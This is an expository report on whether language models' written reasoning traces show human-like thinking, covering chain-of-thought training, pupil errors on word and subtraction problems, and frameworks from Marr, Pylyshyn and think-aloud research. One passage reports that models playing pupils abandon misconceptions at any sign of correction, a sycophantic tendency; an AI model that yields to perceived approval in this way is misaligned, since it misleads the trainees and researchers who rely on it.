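# Step-by-Step Solutions as Evidence of Cognitive Plausibility in Language Models

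## The inference from written steps to human-like thinking

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out step-by-step solutions to arithmetic and logic problems before giving an answer. These solutions often resemble a pupil's written work. The steps come in a familiar order, harder problems tend to get longer solutions, and some of the mistakes are ones that people make too. Psychologists have long used people's written steps, errors and solving times as evidence of how people think. Someone might treat a model's steps the same way and conclude that the model works through the problem much as a person would. Whether that conclusion follows is a question about cognitive plausibility, which is roughly how far a system could be a correct account of how people do a task.

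### From next tokens to long solutions

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of mostly human writing.

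The text a model has already written is part of the input for what it writes next, so a written step can, at least in principle, affect the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this by placing eight worked examples before the question. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution shows that the cans hold 6 balls before adding 5 and 6. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models. Small models gained nothing from it and produced fluent steps that made no sense. Other researchers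 found in the same year that simply telling a model to think step by step could produce similar text.

The intermediate text is called a chain of thought, or trace. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that it could equally be called a solution, but they preferred "chain of thought" because the text "mimics a step-by-step thought process". The term therefore implied a resemblance to human thinking from the start.

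Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long trace without any such prompting, because their training has rewarded it. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described how this works in unusual detail. For a model named R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary language model and had it write 16 attempts at each question. A simple program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the working and the answer in their proper places. It gave no reward for the content of the working. The training procedure then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

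advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. Over about ten thousand rounds with different questions, the traces grew much longer and began to include checks and second approaches. The word "wait" suddenly became common. Accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

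That looks like fairly good evidence that human-like habits arose by themselves, though the network had already been trained on a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning began. The released model, R1, provides weaker evidence. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI had human annotators rewrite traces in a natural conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more of them to match, and had people check the results. It trained R1 on these texts before R1's own reinforcement learning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 writes "I". The company says it made these choices mainly to improve user experience, and it warns that the vivid style reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

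*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace that reads like human thinking. The problem is about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 gets the right total, 3, quite early, then repeatedly returns to what "half that much" might refer to. Near the beginning it writes, "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". A teacher would have reason to pay attention if a pupil wrote this, but R1 may only be reproducing a habit of style from its training texts.

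### The same wrong step from a child and from a model

The example throughout is a small word problem. Alice has 5 apples. She has 3 more than Bob. How many does Bob have? The answer is 2. The tempting wrong answer is 8, reached by the written step "5 + 3 = 8".

Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, use a nearly identical apple problem to explain why the wording can mislead. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" and "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" state the same fact, but "fewer" suggests subtraction, which the problem requires, while "more" suggests addition. Children find the "more" wording harder.

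A child can get to 8 by a shortcut that psychologists call direct translation. *Word problems* (2015), a review of what makes such problems difficult, describes how the pupil picks out the numbers and the keyword, links "more" with adding, and calculates without picturing who has more apples than whom. Many teachers encourage this. In a survey that Education Week (2025) reported, 70% of mathematics teachers said they ask pupils to look for keywords "every time" they solve a word problem.

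After a language model has written "Alice has 5 apples and she has 3 more, so 5", the next token will probably be a plus or a minus sign. If "more" mostly appeared with addition in the training text, the model may give the plus sign the higher probability. The rest is then nearly automatic, since "5 + 3 =" is almost always followed by 8. Current models rarely miss a question this easy, but Opedal and colleagues found that models available in early 2024 were less accurate on the misleading wording, and they think patterns in the training data are the most likely reason.

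The two written solutions are identical, and at a coarse enough level of description so are the mechanisms, since both link "more" to addition. Any claim of plausibility therefore has to name its level of description. At a finer level, the child has skipped a step that other children take, building a mental model of the situation, and may well take it if a teacher puts real apples on the table. The line "5 + 3 = 8" doesn't show what the language model would do differently, or under what conditions. It doesn't settle how the child reached the answer either. Some psychologists suppose that children try to rephrase the sentence as a statement about Bob and make a mistake in doing so, which is a different process from matching keywords but also gives 8.

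### The inference, premise by premise

Set out in full, the reasoning from written steps to a human-like mechanism runs like this:

1. The model's written steps show a feature F that human solutions also show.
2. In people, F comes from mechanism M.
3. The written steps carry or report the computation that yields the model's answer.
4. M explains F in the model better than any rival explanation does.
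5. So the model is cognitively plausible at the level of M.

In the apples case, F is the step "5 + 3 = 8" on problems where the word "more" is misleading, and M is direct translation. F could also be a property of the whole trace, such as its length. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) calls that version process-trace linking, in which the researcher assumes that some property of the intermediate text corresponds to the course of human processing, for instance that more tokens correspond to more time or effort.

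Readers can check only Premise 1 by looking at the text. Premise 2 is only about people, so evidence from models cannot support it. If psychologists are wrong about why children write 8, then applying their explanation to a model that also writes 8 repeats the mistake.

The "or" in Premise 3 joins two different claims. Steps *carry* the computation if the network uses them to get to the answer, as it would if the plus sign in the trace led to the 8. Steps *report* the computation if they correctly describe work inside the network. A trace could do one without the other, or neither. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) still treats the relation between traces and the underlying computation as unclear.

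The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because an inference to the best explanation is only as good as its list of rival explanations. If direct translation and a statistical habit of the training text both make 8 very likely, then observing 8 is almost no evidence for one over the other. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises this objection to Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. General-purpose models with fairly simple prompting and retrieval fitted the human data about as well, so Centaur's good fit could not show that it has the mechanisms people have.

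### Who relies on it

Cognitive scientists need the whole argument, including its conclusion, because they want models of the mind. If a model solved problems as people do, researchers could easily try out thousands of problems or alter the learner. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that readable, human-like traces allow researchers to analyse a model's problem solving with methods developed for people. Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025), the models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer, and the two researchers see this as one way in which reasoning models think like humans. But traces contain errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, so they suspect that the real computation happens in some non-linguistic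 form rather than in the words of the trace. Their version of premise 3 therefore rests on the trace's length, not its content. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe a current debate over whether the match in length reflects the structure of the computation or only wordiness.

Educators want simulated pupils so that trainee teachers can practise and designers can test lessons before any child sees them. A model that always answers 2 is useless for this purpose. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, train models to reproduce the wrong answers that particular misconceptions lead to. A simulated pupil must also respond realistically after writing 8. If a trainee teacher replies, "Are you sure? Look again," a child who believes that "more" means add may well look again and add again. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found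 that models in the pupil's role tend to treat any sign of correction as a cue to drop the misconception and work out the right answer. The trainee would wrongly conclude that questioning an answer is enough to correct a misconception. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, warn more generally that fluent conversation can hide unrealistic errors and unrealistic learning. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared model-written thinking aloud with that of real learners and judged it too coherent, too wordy and too confident. Educators need somewhat less from the inference than cognitive scientists do, because a simulated pupil only has to respond to teaching the way a real one does, whatever mechanism produces its responses.

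People who read traces to learn how a model reached its answer need only premise 3. An engineer who finds "5 + 3 = 8" in a trace wants to know whether misreading "more" caused the error, and it doesn't matter whether children do the same. Wei and colleagues recommended chains of thought partly because they provide "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but conceded that fully explaining the computation behind an answer was still an open problem. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), and outsiders may be reading a rewritten summary instead.

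### Reasoning well and reasoning as people do

This does not settle whether language models "really" reason, though the two questions are often confused. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the model's written steps work more like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Both accept the result but disagree about how the model reached it, and we can't determine who is right from the correctness of the proof.

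Machines can solve problems in ways that people don't. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s relied on brute-force search through far more positions than a human player could consider. DeepSeek-AI left R1-Zero's working unconstrained partly in the hope that it would find better, non-human ways of reasoning, which human examples might have kept it from finding. If that hope had been fully met, R1-Zero would be a poor model of human thinking even though it reasoned extremely well.

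A model can also resemble people while reasoning badly. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, describes current models as excellent solvers that have perfected a skill pupils also have, solving word problems without making sense of them. If that is right, the models resemble people in a weakness that high scores conceal. A system that answers 8 to the question about Bob's apples has reasoned badly, but it might still be a better model of an eight-year-old than one that answers 2.

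## What cognitive plausibility means for a language model

A system is cognitively plausible to the degree that it could be a correct account of how a particular group of people do a task, at a particular level of detail. For example, if two procedures both fit everything psychologists know about how pupils subtract, both are plausible, even though a given pupil uses at most one of them on a given sum.

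People also use the phrase more loosely. Some mean only that a model's output reads as if a person had written it. Others mean that the network resembles brain tissue, which is called biological plausibility. Some also infer from a model's plausibility that it thinks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that a perfect model of cognition would replicate cognitive processes, and that for a functionalist, who holds that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, anything that replicates those processes has them. Real models are nowhere near perfect, though, and a short program might be a good account of how pupils subtract without anyone supposing that it has a mind.

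### Three programs that subtract

Suppose three programs subtract whole numbers up to 999 and never make a mistake. The table program stores the answers to all of these problems, about half a million, and looks up the one it needs. The column program uses the method pupils learn at school, working from right to left and borrowing from the next column when the top digit is too small. The counting program starts at the smaller number, counts up to the larger one and reports how many counts it took.

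Let a step be one fetch for the table program, one column or one borrow for the column program, and one count for the counting program. The costs are then:

| Problem | Table program | Column program | Counting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 − 58 = 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 68 − 12 = 56 | 1 | 2 | 56 |
| 462 − 458 = 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The programs give the same answers, but 68 − 12 is the easiest of these problems for the column program and by far the hardest for the counting program. Changing 62 − 58 to 462 − 458 adds a step for the column program and makes no difference to the counting program.

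In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels for analysing a system, which are now the usual vocabulary in cognitive science. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. At the computational level, researchers ask what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. In Marr's example of a cash register, shoppers expect the same total whatever order the items are rung up in, and the rules of arithmetic capture that expectation without describing how the machine works. The three subtraction programs are identical at this level. They differ at the algorithmic level, which concerns the representations a system uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level concerns how the system physically carries out those steps. For example, either a laptop or a pupil with a pencil can carry out the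 column program.

Even at the computational level, it is unclear what problem a language model is solving. On a subtraction test, it might be subtracting, or it might be predicting the next token, which is what training rewarded. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. Someone counting letters one by one has no such reason to do worse at 29. A model could therefore match people's answers on a test whose answers are common numbers and still be solving a different problem.

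McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, found the three-level scheme promising but misleading. One difficulty is that the algorithmic level can itself contain several levels, as it does in subtraction. "Subtract the units column" is a single step in the table above, but a child who does it on her fingers is following a smaller algorithm to complete that step.

### Weak and strong equivalence

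The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction between two ways a program can match a person. The program and the person are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm using the same basic operations. All three subtraction programs are weakly equivalent to a pupil who never makes mistakes, but at most one of them could be strongly equivalent to that pupil.

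Pylyshyn called a system's stock of basic operations its functional architecture. According to *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, an operation is basic when how it works is explained physically, without breaking it down into further mental steps. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) uses the example of looking up a stored item to show why the choice of basic operations matters. On a machine that can go straight to an item by name, the number of steps hardly depends on how many items are stored. A machine that has to move along a tape can imitate the same procedure, but the number of steps then grows with the square of the number of items. Both machines could be described as looking up the answer, although they are not doing the same thing.

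Pylyshyn turned this into a test he called complexity equivalence. Two processes pass only if their use of time or other resources varies in the same way with the input. Total time is irrelevant, since a laptop is much faster than a child. The same problems must take more resources in both processes, and resource use must rise as steeply in one as in the other. No two of the subtraction programs are equivalent by this test.

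Pylyshyn considered the test necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. If someone gave the table program a second column listing how long pupils take over each problem, and had it wait that long before answering, both its answers and its times would match, but we would still learn nothing from it about how pupils subtract. Pylyshyn wrote that cognitive theorists would reject any system that generated a response time as just another output, however well the times fitted, because the time should be a by-product of working out the answer in the way people do. This standard is useful for judging a language model whose training included human solutions of human length.

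An old objection holds that psychologists observe only behaviour, so they can establish at most weak equivalence. Pylyshyn replied that there are different kinds of behaviour. A model must produce the same answer as a pupil, whereas her solving time and her remarks while thinking aloud are evidence about how she produced it. He added that physicists also have only observations, yet nobody concludes that the shape of the earth is unknowable. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, however, argues that researchers cannot choose between competing computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state, so they must study the procedures and the brain together.

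Language models are easier to investigate than people. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) notes that researchers can alter a network precisely and then undo the change, which would be impossible or unethical with a person. But human cognition remains as hard to study as before, and even complete knowledge of a network would not establish strong equivalence if we didn't know which operations are basic in people.

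A language model's written steps may not show how it reached its answer. Suppose a model solves 62 − 58 by writing that 2 is less than 8, so it borrows, that 12 − 8 is 4, and that 5 − 5 is 0. These steps match the column program. But the network might have got from "12 − 8" to "4" by retrieving a memorised fact, as many adults would, or it might have worked out the whole answer before writing anything. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of problem solving through people's spoken thoughts, saw the same danger in their own method. In a 1972 passage that Pylyshyn quotes, they warned that if the essential problem solving happens inside one of the listed operations, the description may be true as far as it goes but is superficial, because it leaves the important steps unexplained. A model's trace could be superficial in this sense even if every line were correct arithmetic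 in the order a pupil would use, because the important steps might not be written down.

### The model that leaves nothing out

No language model could plausibly achieve strong equivalence in the strict sense, because its basic operations are multiplications of large arrays of numbers, and nobody thinks pupils do those when they borrow a ten. But every model omits something. The column program, for example, leaves out pupils' fingers and their boredom. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Arturo Rosenblueth made this point in 1945 when they remarked that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. If omissions disqualified a model, the only acceptable model of anything would be the thing itself, which would not help explain how it works.

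*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* replies that plausibility is a matter of degree. Models range from the purely functional, which reproduce what a mind does by any means, to the complete replica, which nobody can build. Useful models lie in between, and the modeller has to choose a level of description and enforce the constraints that belong to it. This seems right to me, but it also needs a rule for deciding which omissions matter.

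A reasonable criterion is that an omission matters if it would change the predictions at the chosen level of description. An account of why borrowing makes a subtraction problem harder can leave out boredom, but probably not the limits of memory, because a pupil who borrows has to remember that the next digit is now one smaller.

The level also settles a disagreement over whether aeroplanes can help explain how birds fly. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly so differently from birds that they cannot explain bird flight. Ku and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that aerodynamics constrains anything that flies and so helps to explain birds. We can learn about lift from an aeroplane because lift is part of the problem of flight, but we cannot learn how birds flap.

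### Behaviour, representations and procedures

Lisa Beinborn and Nora Hollenstein's book *Cognitive Plausibility in Natural Language Processing* divides cognitive plausibility into similarity to people in behavioural patterns, in representational structure and in procedural strategies. Matusevych's (2024) review of the book describes how researchers test each one. For behaviour, they check whether the same items are difficult for a model and for people, or alter the input and see where the model fails. For representations, they measure which items lie close together inside the network, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether a feature is present there. For procedures, much of the work concerns reading, where researchers can compare the weight a network gives each word with the time people spend looking at it.

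The column subtraction program represents 62 as a 6 and a 2 in separate places, while the counting program needs only a quantity that it can increase by one. A language model might represent numbers as strings of digits, as the column program does, but never borrow. It would then have representational but not procedural plausibility for pupils who use the column method. In the terms used in the rest of this report, behavioural plausibility requires a behavioural match, and representational and procedural plausibility together make up a process match.

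In *Towards Cognitively More Plausible Models*, the book's closing chapter, Beinborn and Hollenstein (2024) admit that they had hoped to define what makes a model plausible but did not. They found no single approach that improves a model on all three dimensions. They recommend treating plausibility as "a graded concept" and comparing models on clearly defined aspects. They also want more attention to how performance breaks down under poor conditions, which makes sense given how little we can learn from the three programs while everything goes well.

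### Putting a number on it

Antonio Lieto, of the University of Salerno, has tried to make the comparison quantitative. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, which he wrote with four colleagues, applies his Minimal Cognitive Grid. It has three dimensions:

- **Functional/structural ratio.** Researchers take a theory of how people do the task, list the mechanisms it requires and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. S is the total weight of the mechanisms the system really has, and F = 1 − S is the share it imitates only in effect. The ratio is F ÷ (S + 0.01), where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A further formula converts the ratio into a structure score between 0 and 1, which comes out very close to S.
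- **Generality.** This is the range of human abilities the system covers. Half the score is for sensing and movement, and half for four cognitive domains such as language and quantitative knowledge.
- **Performance match.** This combines closeness to people in accuracy, in patterns of error and in response time.

The overall score gives structure as much weight as the other two put together:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance match

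Lieto and his colleagues scored Centaur, the model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a game in which players make two choices in a row to win a reward. They credited Centaur with only one of the mechanisms that the standard theory of the game requires, which was keeping earlier information available. That mechanism was worth one sixth, so Centaur scored 0.17 for structure. It scored 0.37 for generality, 0.96 for performance match and 0.42 overall.

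The same arithmetic can be applied to subtraction. A table program that stores real pupils' answers, including their mistakes, and reproduces their solving times as delays would match their performance perfectly but have none of their mechanisms, so it would score about 0.27. A faithful model of the column method that also matched pupils' performance, but could do nothing else, would score about 0.77. The faithful model rightly scores higher, but it loses nearly all of the missing 0.23 because it cannot see, move or hold a conversation. Those abilities have no bearing on whether it subtracts as pupils do.

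The figures also depend on judgement and are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. When Lieto and his colleagues varied the weights by 30%, Centaur's total ranged from 0.32 to 0.51. The structure score measures agreement with a theory about people, and that theory may be wrong. The grid is most useful for making researchers write down which mechanisms they think matter.

### Linking a model's measurements to people's

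The grid has no response-time score for Centaur, because a program's running time depends on the hardware and not on how hard people find the question. More generally, psychologists record seconds and button presses while a network produces probabilities and text, so comparing them requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which measure in the model corresponds to which measure in people. Shah and colleagues describe four common kinds of linking hypothesis.

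*Similarity* links use distances between the network's internal representations. If the representations of 58 and 62 are close together, a researcher might predict that people will be slow to say which number is larger. The prediction depends on which layer she examines and how she measures distance, and the measure she chooses may have no psychological meaning.

*Surprisal* links use a token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. In base 2, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 0.05 has about 4.3 bits. Researchers usually assume that people take longer over words with higher surprisal. This assumption has worked well in studies of reading, but larger models, which predict text better, do not necessarily predict reading times better.

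*Prompting* is the most direct link between a model and human data. The researcher gives the model the same instructions that people received and compares its answers with theirs, often repeating the prompt many times to compare the distributions of answers. However, small changes in wording can alter the results, and a model's answers may reflect a general tendency, such as answering yes.

*Process-trace* links, such as the one from trace length to human effort, are open to every doubt about whether the written steps have anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

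A model can fit human measurements closely under one link but not under another. Shah and colleagues therefore hold that a model is "aligned" with people, meaning that its outputs correspond systematically to human measurements, only under a stated link. They place the choice of link second in a sequence of four stages. For the question of whether borrowing is hard for a model, the stages might run as follows.

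The researcher first adapts the task. Pupils see one number written above another, while the model gets a line of text, so she has to make sure that borrowing still separates the hard problems from the easy ones. Next she states how the model's output relates to the pupils' behaviour, for instance that a longer trace corresponds to a longer solving time. Then she measures the fit. An overall correlation can mislead if most of her problems differ mainly in the number of digits. Trace lengths could closely match pupils' solving times because both increase with the number of digits, even if borrowing has no effect on the model's traces. She needs pairs such as 68 − 12 and 62 − 18, which have the same number of digits but differ in whether the pupil must borrow.

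The last stage is to compare the model with other models, altered versions of itself, and simple statistical baselines. Shah and colleagues say that success with a single model is at most a proof of possibility. If a program that only counts digits fits pupils' times just as well, the language model's fit is no evidence that it borrows.

### Whether prediction is enough

Some researchers think that broad predictive success already makes a language model a useful cognitive model. Lin accepts that these networks learn and compute differently from people, but argues that they may have learned to solve problems that human minds also face, such as keeping track of a pronoun over a long sentence. Similar behaviour is then a reason to look for similar solutions. Another argument is that a model that predicts what people will do in a new experiment is useful in practice, however it works internally.

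Centaur's results lend this side some support. In the game where it scored so poorly for structure, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the standard psychological model, which is built from the learning and planning mechanisms that Centaur was marked down for lacking. Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 0.60, compared with about 0.56 for the psychological model. The grid's formula penalises any distance from the baseline, including an improvement on it, so Centaur's better predictions slightly lowered its accuracy score.

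Those who require structural constraints answer that Centaur was trained to predict human choices, so its good fit is unsurprising and leaves open how the model achieves it. Pylyshyn had argued more generally, decades earlier, that matching observations is not the goal of science and that a theory with as many adjustable parts as data points explains nothing. *Representation in large language models* adds the broader constraint that a model that works by representing its subject matter is a better candidate for a cognitive model than one that relies on memorisation and table look-up.

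The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because some predictions are harder to make than others. A table of pupils' past answers predicts those answers perfectly but can't predict answers to problems that aren't in it. The column program can predict which new problems will be hard. With a limit on memory, it can also predict what happens when pupils have to subtract in their heads and can't write down what they have borrowed. If a model kept predicting correctly after changes like these, it would be hard to dismiss as a mere imitation, even if nobody had yet found borrowing inside it. Correct predictions on more problems of the familiar kind are much weaker evidence, however many there are, though they may be enough for a designer who wants to know which questions a class will get wrong.

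### Whose cognition, at what level, by what measure

A claim of plausibility is too vague to test unless it specifies which people it is about. Some pupils subtract in columns, others count up, and adults remember many of the answers. If half of a class uses each written method, the average for 68 − 12 is 29 steps, counted as in the earlier table, but no pupil takes 29 steps. This problem is especially likely with language models, because they learn from the pooled writing of many people and researchers usually compare them with a human average. Lin points out that this writing comes disproportionately from Western, educated and rich societies. He also cites a replication of 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, in which the model's answers to six of the studies barely varied, although people's had. Such a model might resemble the typical respondent and still be a poor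 account of any actual group.

A claim of cognitive plausibility must also specify the level at which the model is said to resemble people, because a model may solve the same problem by different steps, or write out similar steps while its underlying operations are quite different. The claim must also specify the measure used, including how the model's numbers are linked to the human ones.

The claim "The model subtracts like a child" leaves out which model, which children, the level of comparison and the measure. A testable version would be that a given model matches eight-year-olds who have learnt the column method, at the level of borrowing and column subtraction. The measure would be whether the model's trace lengthens when a problem requires a borrow and the number of digits stays the same. This version could easily be false, and even if it were true, someone could object that a habit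 picked up from textbooks would produce the same lengthening.

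## How psychologists infer thinking from written steps and errors

Premise 2 is that a feature of people's solutions, such as a particular wrong step, comes from a particular mental mechanism. Psychologists support claims like this mainly by recording what people say while solving a problem, or by looking for a single procedure that would produce all of a pupil's answers, including the wrong ones. Both methods work fairly well, but they depend on much that psychologists already know about people.

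### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, the experimenter asks someone to say whatever comes to mind while solving a problem. In Newell and Simon's protocol analysis, the researcher breaks the transcript, or protocol, into short statements, codes each one as a state of the problem or an operation that changes that state, and then tries to write a program that goes through the same states in the same order. A pupil working on 62 − 38 might say, "Two take away eight, I can't, so borrow. Twelve take away eight is four." A program that subtracts column by column would go through those steps, but one that subtracts by counting would not.

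The think-aloud method was prominent in the early years of cognitive science, when it informed some of the first computer models of human thought. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes its later decline largely to the time needed to code transcripts by hand, which limited most studies to a handful of participants.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, explained when researchers can trust what people say about their own thinking. They argued that a psychologist who records speech needs a theory of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rough theory of the balance. Their theory is that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory (psychologists now usually say working memory), the small store that holds whatever a person is currently using.

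Three conditions follow. The person should speak during the task, because afterwards she will have forgotten many of the details. She should report only what she is already thinking about as she does the task. Saying "twelve take away eight" adds almost no work to the subtraction, and describing a mental picture takes some effort to put it into words but shouldn't change the course of her thinking. The experimenter should not ask for reasons. If asked "Why did you borrow?", she has to work out a plausible answer about something she may not have been thinking about, and the extra work may affect how she does the rest of the problem.

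Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether thinking aloud changes how people think. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24, and compared them with 60 people who played without that instruction. On the same problems, those who thought aloud took 125 seconds on average instead of 118 and solved 49% instead of 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups found the same problems hard. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies also found no evidence that thinking aloud changes what people do.

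Even under good conditions, Ericsson and Simon treated a report like any other data, as support for a mechanism if it is difficult to explain without that mechanism, rather than as a direct view of the mind. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. A "yes" is weak evidence, since they could easily say it without remembering anything about their solution. If they immediately name specific subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence, their answer is much harder to explain unless they stored those subgoals in memory while solving the problem. Reports also have gaps, because steps become automatic with practice and drop out of attention. An adult who sees 12 − 8 and says "four" has nothing further to report.

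### When people misreport their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their choices using general beliefs about what causes such choices. Onlookers have the same beliefs, and in several settings people were no better than onlookers at identifying what had influenced them.

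Ericsson and Simon replied that such studies ask for information that people never attended to, so they have to infer an answer rather than remember it. The shoppers presumably weren't thinking about position, so even a perfect record of their thoughts would have left it out. Other critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report.

Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, presents the dispute as typical of polarised views about introspection. For arithmetic, though, the two sides are fairly easy to reconcile. A pupil who says "eight take away two is six" while working on 62 − 38 gives good evidence that she subtracted 2 from 8. If her teacher later asks why she put the 8 first and she says you always take the small number from the big one, she may be remembering a rule or making one up to satisfy the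 teacher. Ericsson and Simon would trust her first statement and be wary of the second, and Nisbett and Wilson's evidence does not contradict that. Timing also matters, since *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision revealed more intermediate steps than people who reported afterwards.

Psychologists still disagree about how much of thinking passes through attention. The share probably varies by task and is probably near the high end for long subtraction, at least for beginners.

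### Diagnosing a faulty procedure from wrong answers

Mistakes can reveal a pupil's procedure even when the pupil doesn't explain it. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the units digit, so he wrote 3191 for 2975 + 1828. This sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where he worked out that 8 × 6 is 48 and wrote down the 4. Brown and colleagues concluded that students are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure.

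Brown and Burton built a program called BUGGY on this idea. It represents a skill as a network of small sub-procedures, some of which have faulty versions, called bugs. Given a bug, the program can work through any problem and print the answer that a pupil with that bug should give. Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory* that to say a pupil has a bug is to predict both which problems she will get wrong and which digits she will write.

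A pupil with the Smaller-From-Larger bug subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 62 − 38, she takes 2 from 8 in the units column and 3 from 6 in the tens column, and writes 36 instead of 24. That answer alone could have come from a slip or a guess, but the bug also predicts her answers to new problems. The table compares this bug with two others that Brown and VanLehn describe. A pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement adds ten to the top digit but never reduces the next column, and one with Zero-Instead-of-Borrow writes 0 wherever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one.

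| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller-From-Larger | Borrow-No-Decrement | Zero-Instead-of-Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 − 38 | 24 | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| 85 − 47 | 38 | 42 | 48 | 40 |
| 79 − 24 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 403 − 158 | 245 | 355 | 355 | 300 |

The correct answer to 79 − 24 is part of the evidence, because someone who is merely careless has no reason to make mistakes only when a problem requires borrowing. The last row shows why the choice of problems matters. In both columns that need borrowing, the digits differ by 5, so subtracting the smaller digit from the larger gives 5, and so does adding ten to the top digit before subtracting. A teacher who set only problems like this could not tell the first two bugs apart.

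*Are Agents Ready to Teach* (2026), a benchmark for AI teaching systems, includes a set of eight subtraction answers from an imaginary pupil. The Smaller-From-Larger bug reproduces all eight, including the two correct answers on problems without borrowing. Three of the wrong answers are on problems with no zeros, so the pupil's trouble can't be only with zeros. If each of the six wrong answers had one random wrong digit, the chance of all six matching the bug's predictions would be 1 in 9⁶, or about one in half a million. Real mistakes aren't random in this way, but the figure gives some idea of how quickly a consistent pattern becomes hard to dismiss as chance.

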